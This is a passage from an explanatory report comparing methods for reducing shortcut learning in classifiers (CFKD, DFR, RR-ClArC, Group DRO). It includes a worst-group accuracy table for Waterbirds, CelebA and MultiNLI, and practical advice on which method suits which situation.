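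Only CFKD had the advantage of a teacher that was itself a network trained on data with equally large groups. The developer in this scenario lacks such data. The 2023 paper says that this kind of teacher is unsuitable for real use, because anyone with these data should train the classifier on them directly. In practice, a human expert would take its place. In the 2025 test on Squares, the human teacher helped, but less than the network did.

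The study is also not an independent test of CFKD. Bender led the work that introduced the method, and Delzer is a co-author of the 2025 paper. The 2025 and 2026 results for the symmetric settings and Follicles are mostly identical, except that DFR scored 71.9% on symmetric Camelyon17 in 2025 and 63.2% in 2026. The two papers therefore count as roughly one piece of evidence.

### Results with more minority images

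Methods that use group labels have done much better on larger data sets. Sagawa and colleagues compared Group DRO with ordinary training and with sampling all groups equally often. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, words such as "never" are a shortcut for "contradiction". The last three columns show worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Data set | Smallest training group | Its share of the data | Ordinary | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
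|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1.2% | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 1,387 | 0.9% | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 | 0.7% | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Group DRO lowered overall accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The smallest groups made up about the same share of the data as in the 2026 study, so the strength of the correlation cannot explain the better results. The number of images is a more likely reason. The CelebA task is the same as the Blond task, where Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was at most 43.0% with 8 minority images. On Waterbirds, 56 images may have been enough because Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks, while Delzer and Bender trained theirs from random weights.

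These experiments included no method based on concept directions. The 2025 paper comes closest to a direct comparison, varying the number of images for Squares and Smiling. DFR and RR-ClArC improved faster than CFKD as the number of images grew but stayed below it, though CFKD again had the specially trained teacher. CFKD's lead over DFR on Camelyon17 was only about two points with a network pretrained on many tissue images, compared with seven with a network trained from scratch.

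### Which method to choose

Group DRO or DFR is the sensible first choice if group labels already exist and every group has at least several dozen images. DFR takes minutes and needs almost no tuning, so it is worth trying even if the developer expects to need a stronger method. Group DRO suits a network that has not been trained yet, because the developer can then prevent memorisation from the start.

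RR-ClArC is more attractive than training with group labels when a group is tiny or empty, or when the developer can label only a sample of the images. It needs a single direction that represents the shortcut reasonably well. With gender as the shortcut, it gained only about two points even with true labels. The labels should come from people unless the shortcut is as simple as a bright background. If the artifact is easy to insert, a test set poisoned with it can help with tuning the penalty.

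CFKD is the strongest candidate when the shortcut is unknown or too complex for one direction to capture, as long as an expert can judge thousands of edited images and the image generator works well in the relevant field. It also needs the most resources of these methods to run, and needs more as the number of classes grows, because the software edits images from one class towards one other class at a time.

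Delzer and Bender suggest combining RR-ClArC's penalty with Group DRO's loss during fine-tuning, since both can use the same labels, but they have not tested the combination.
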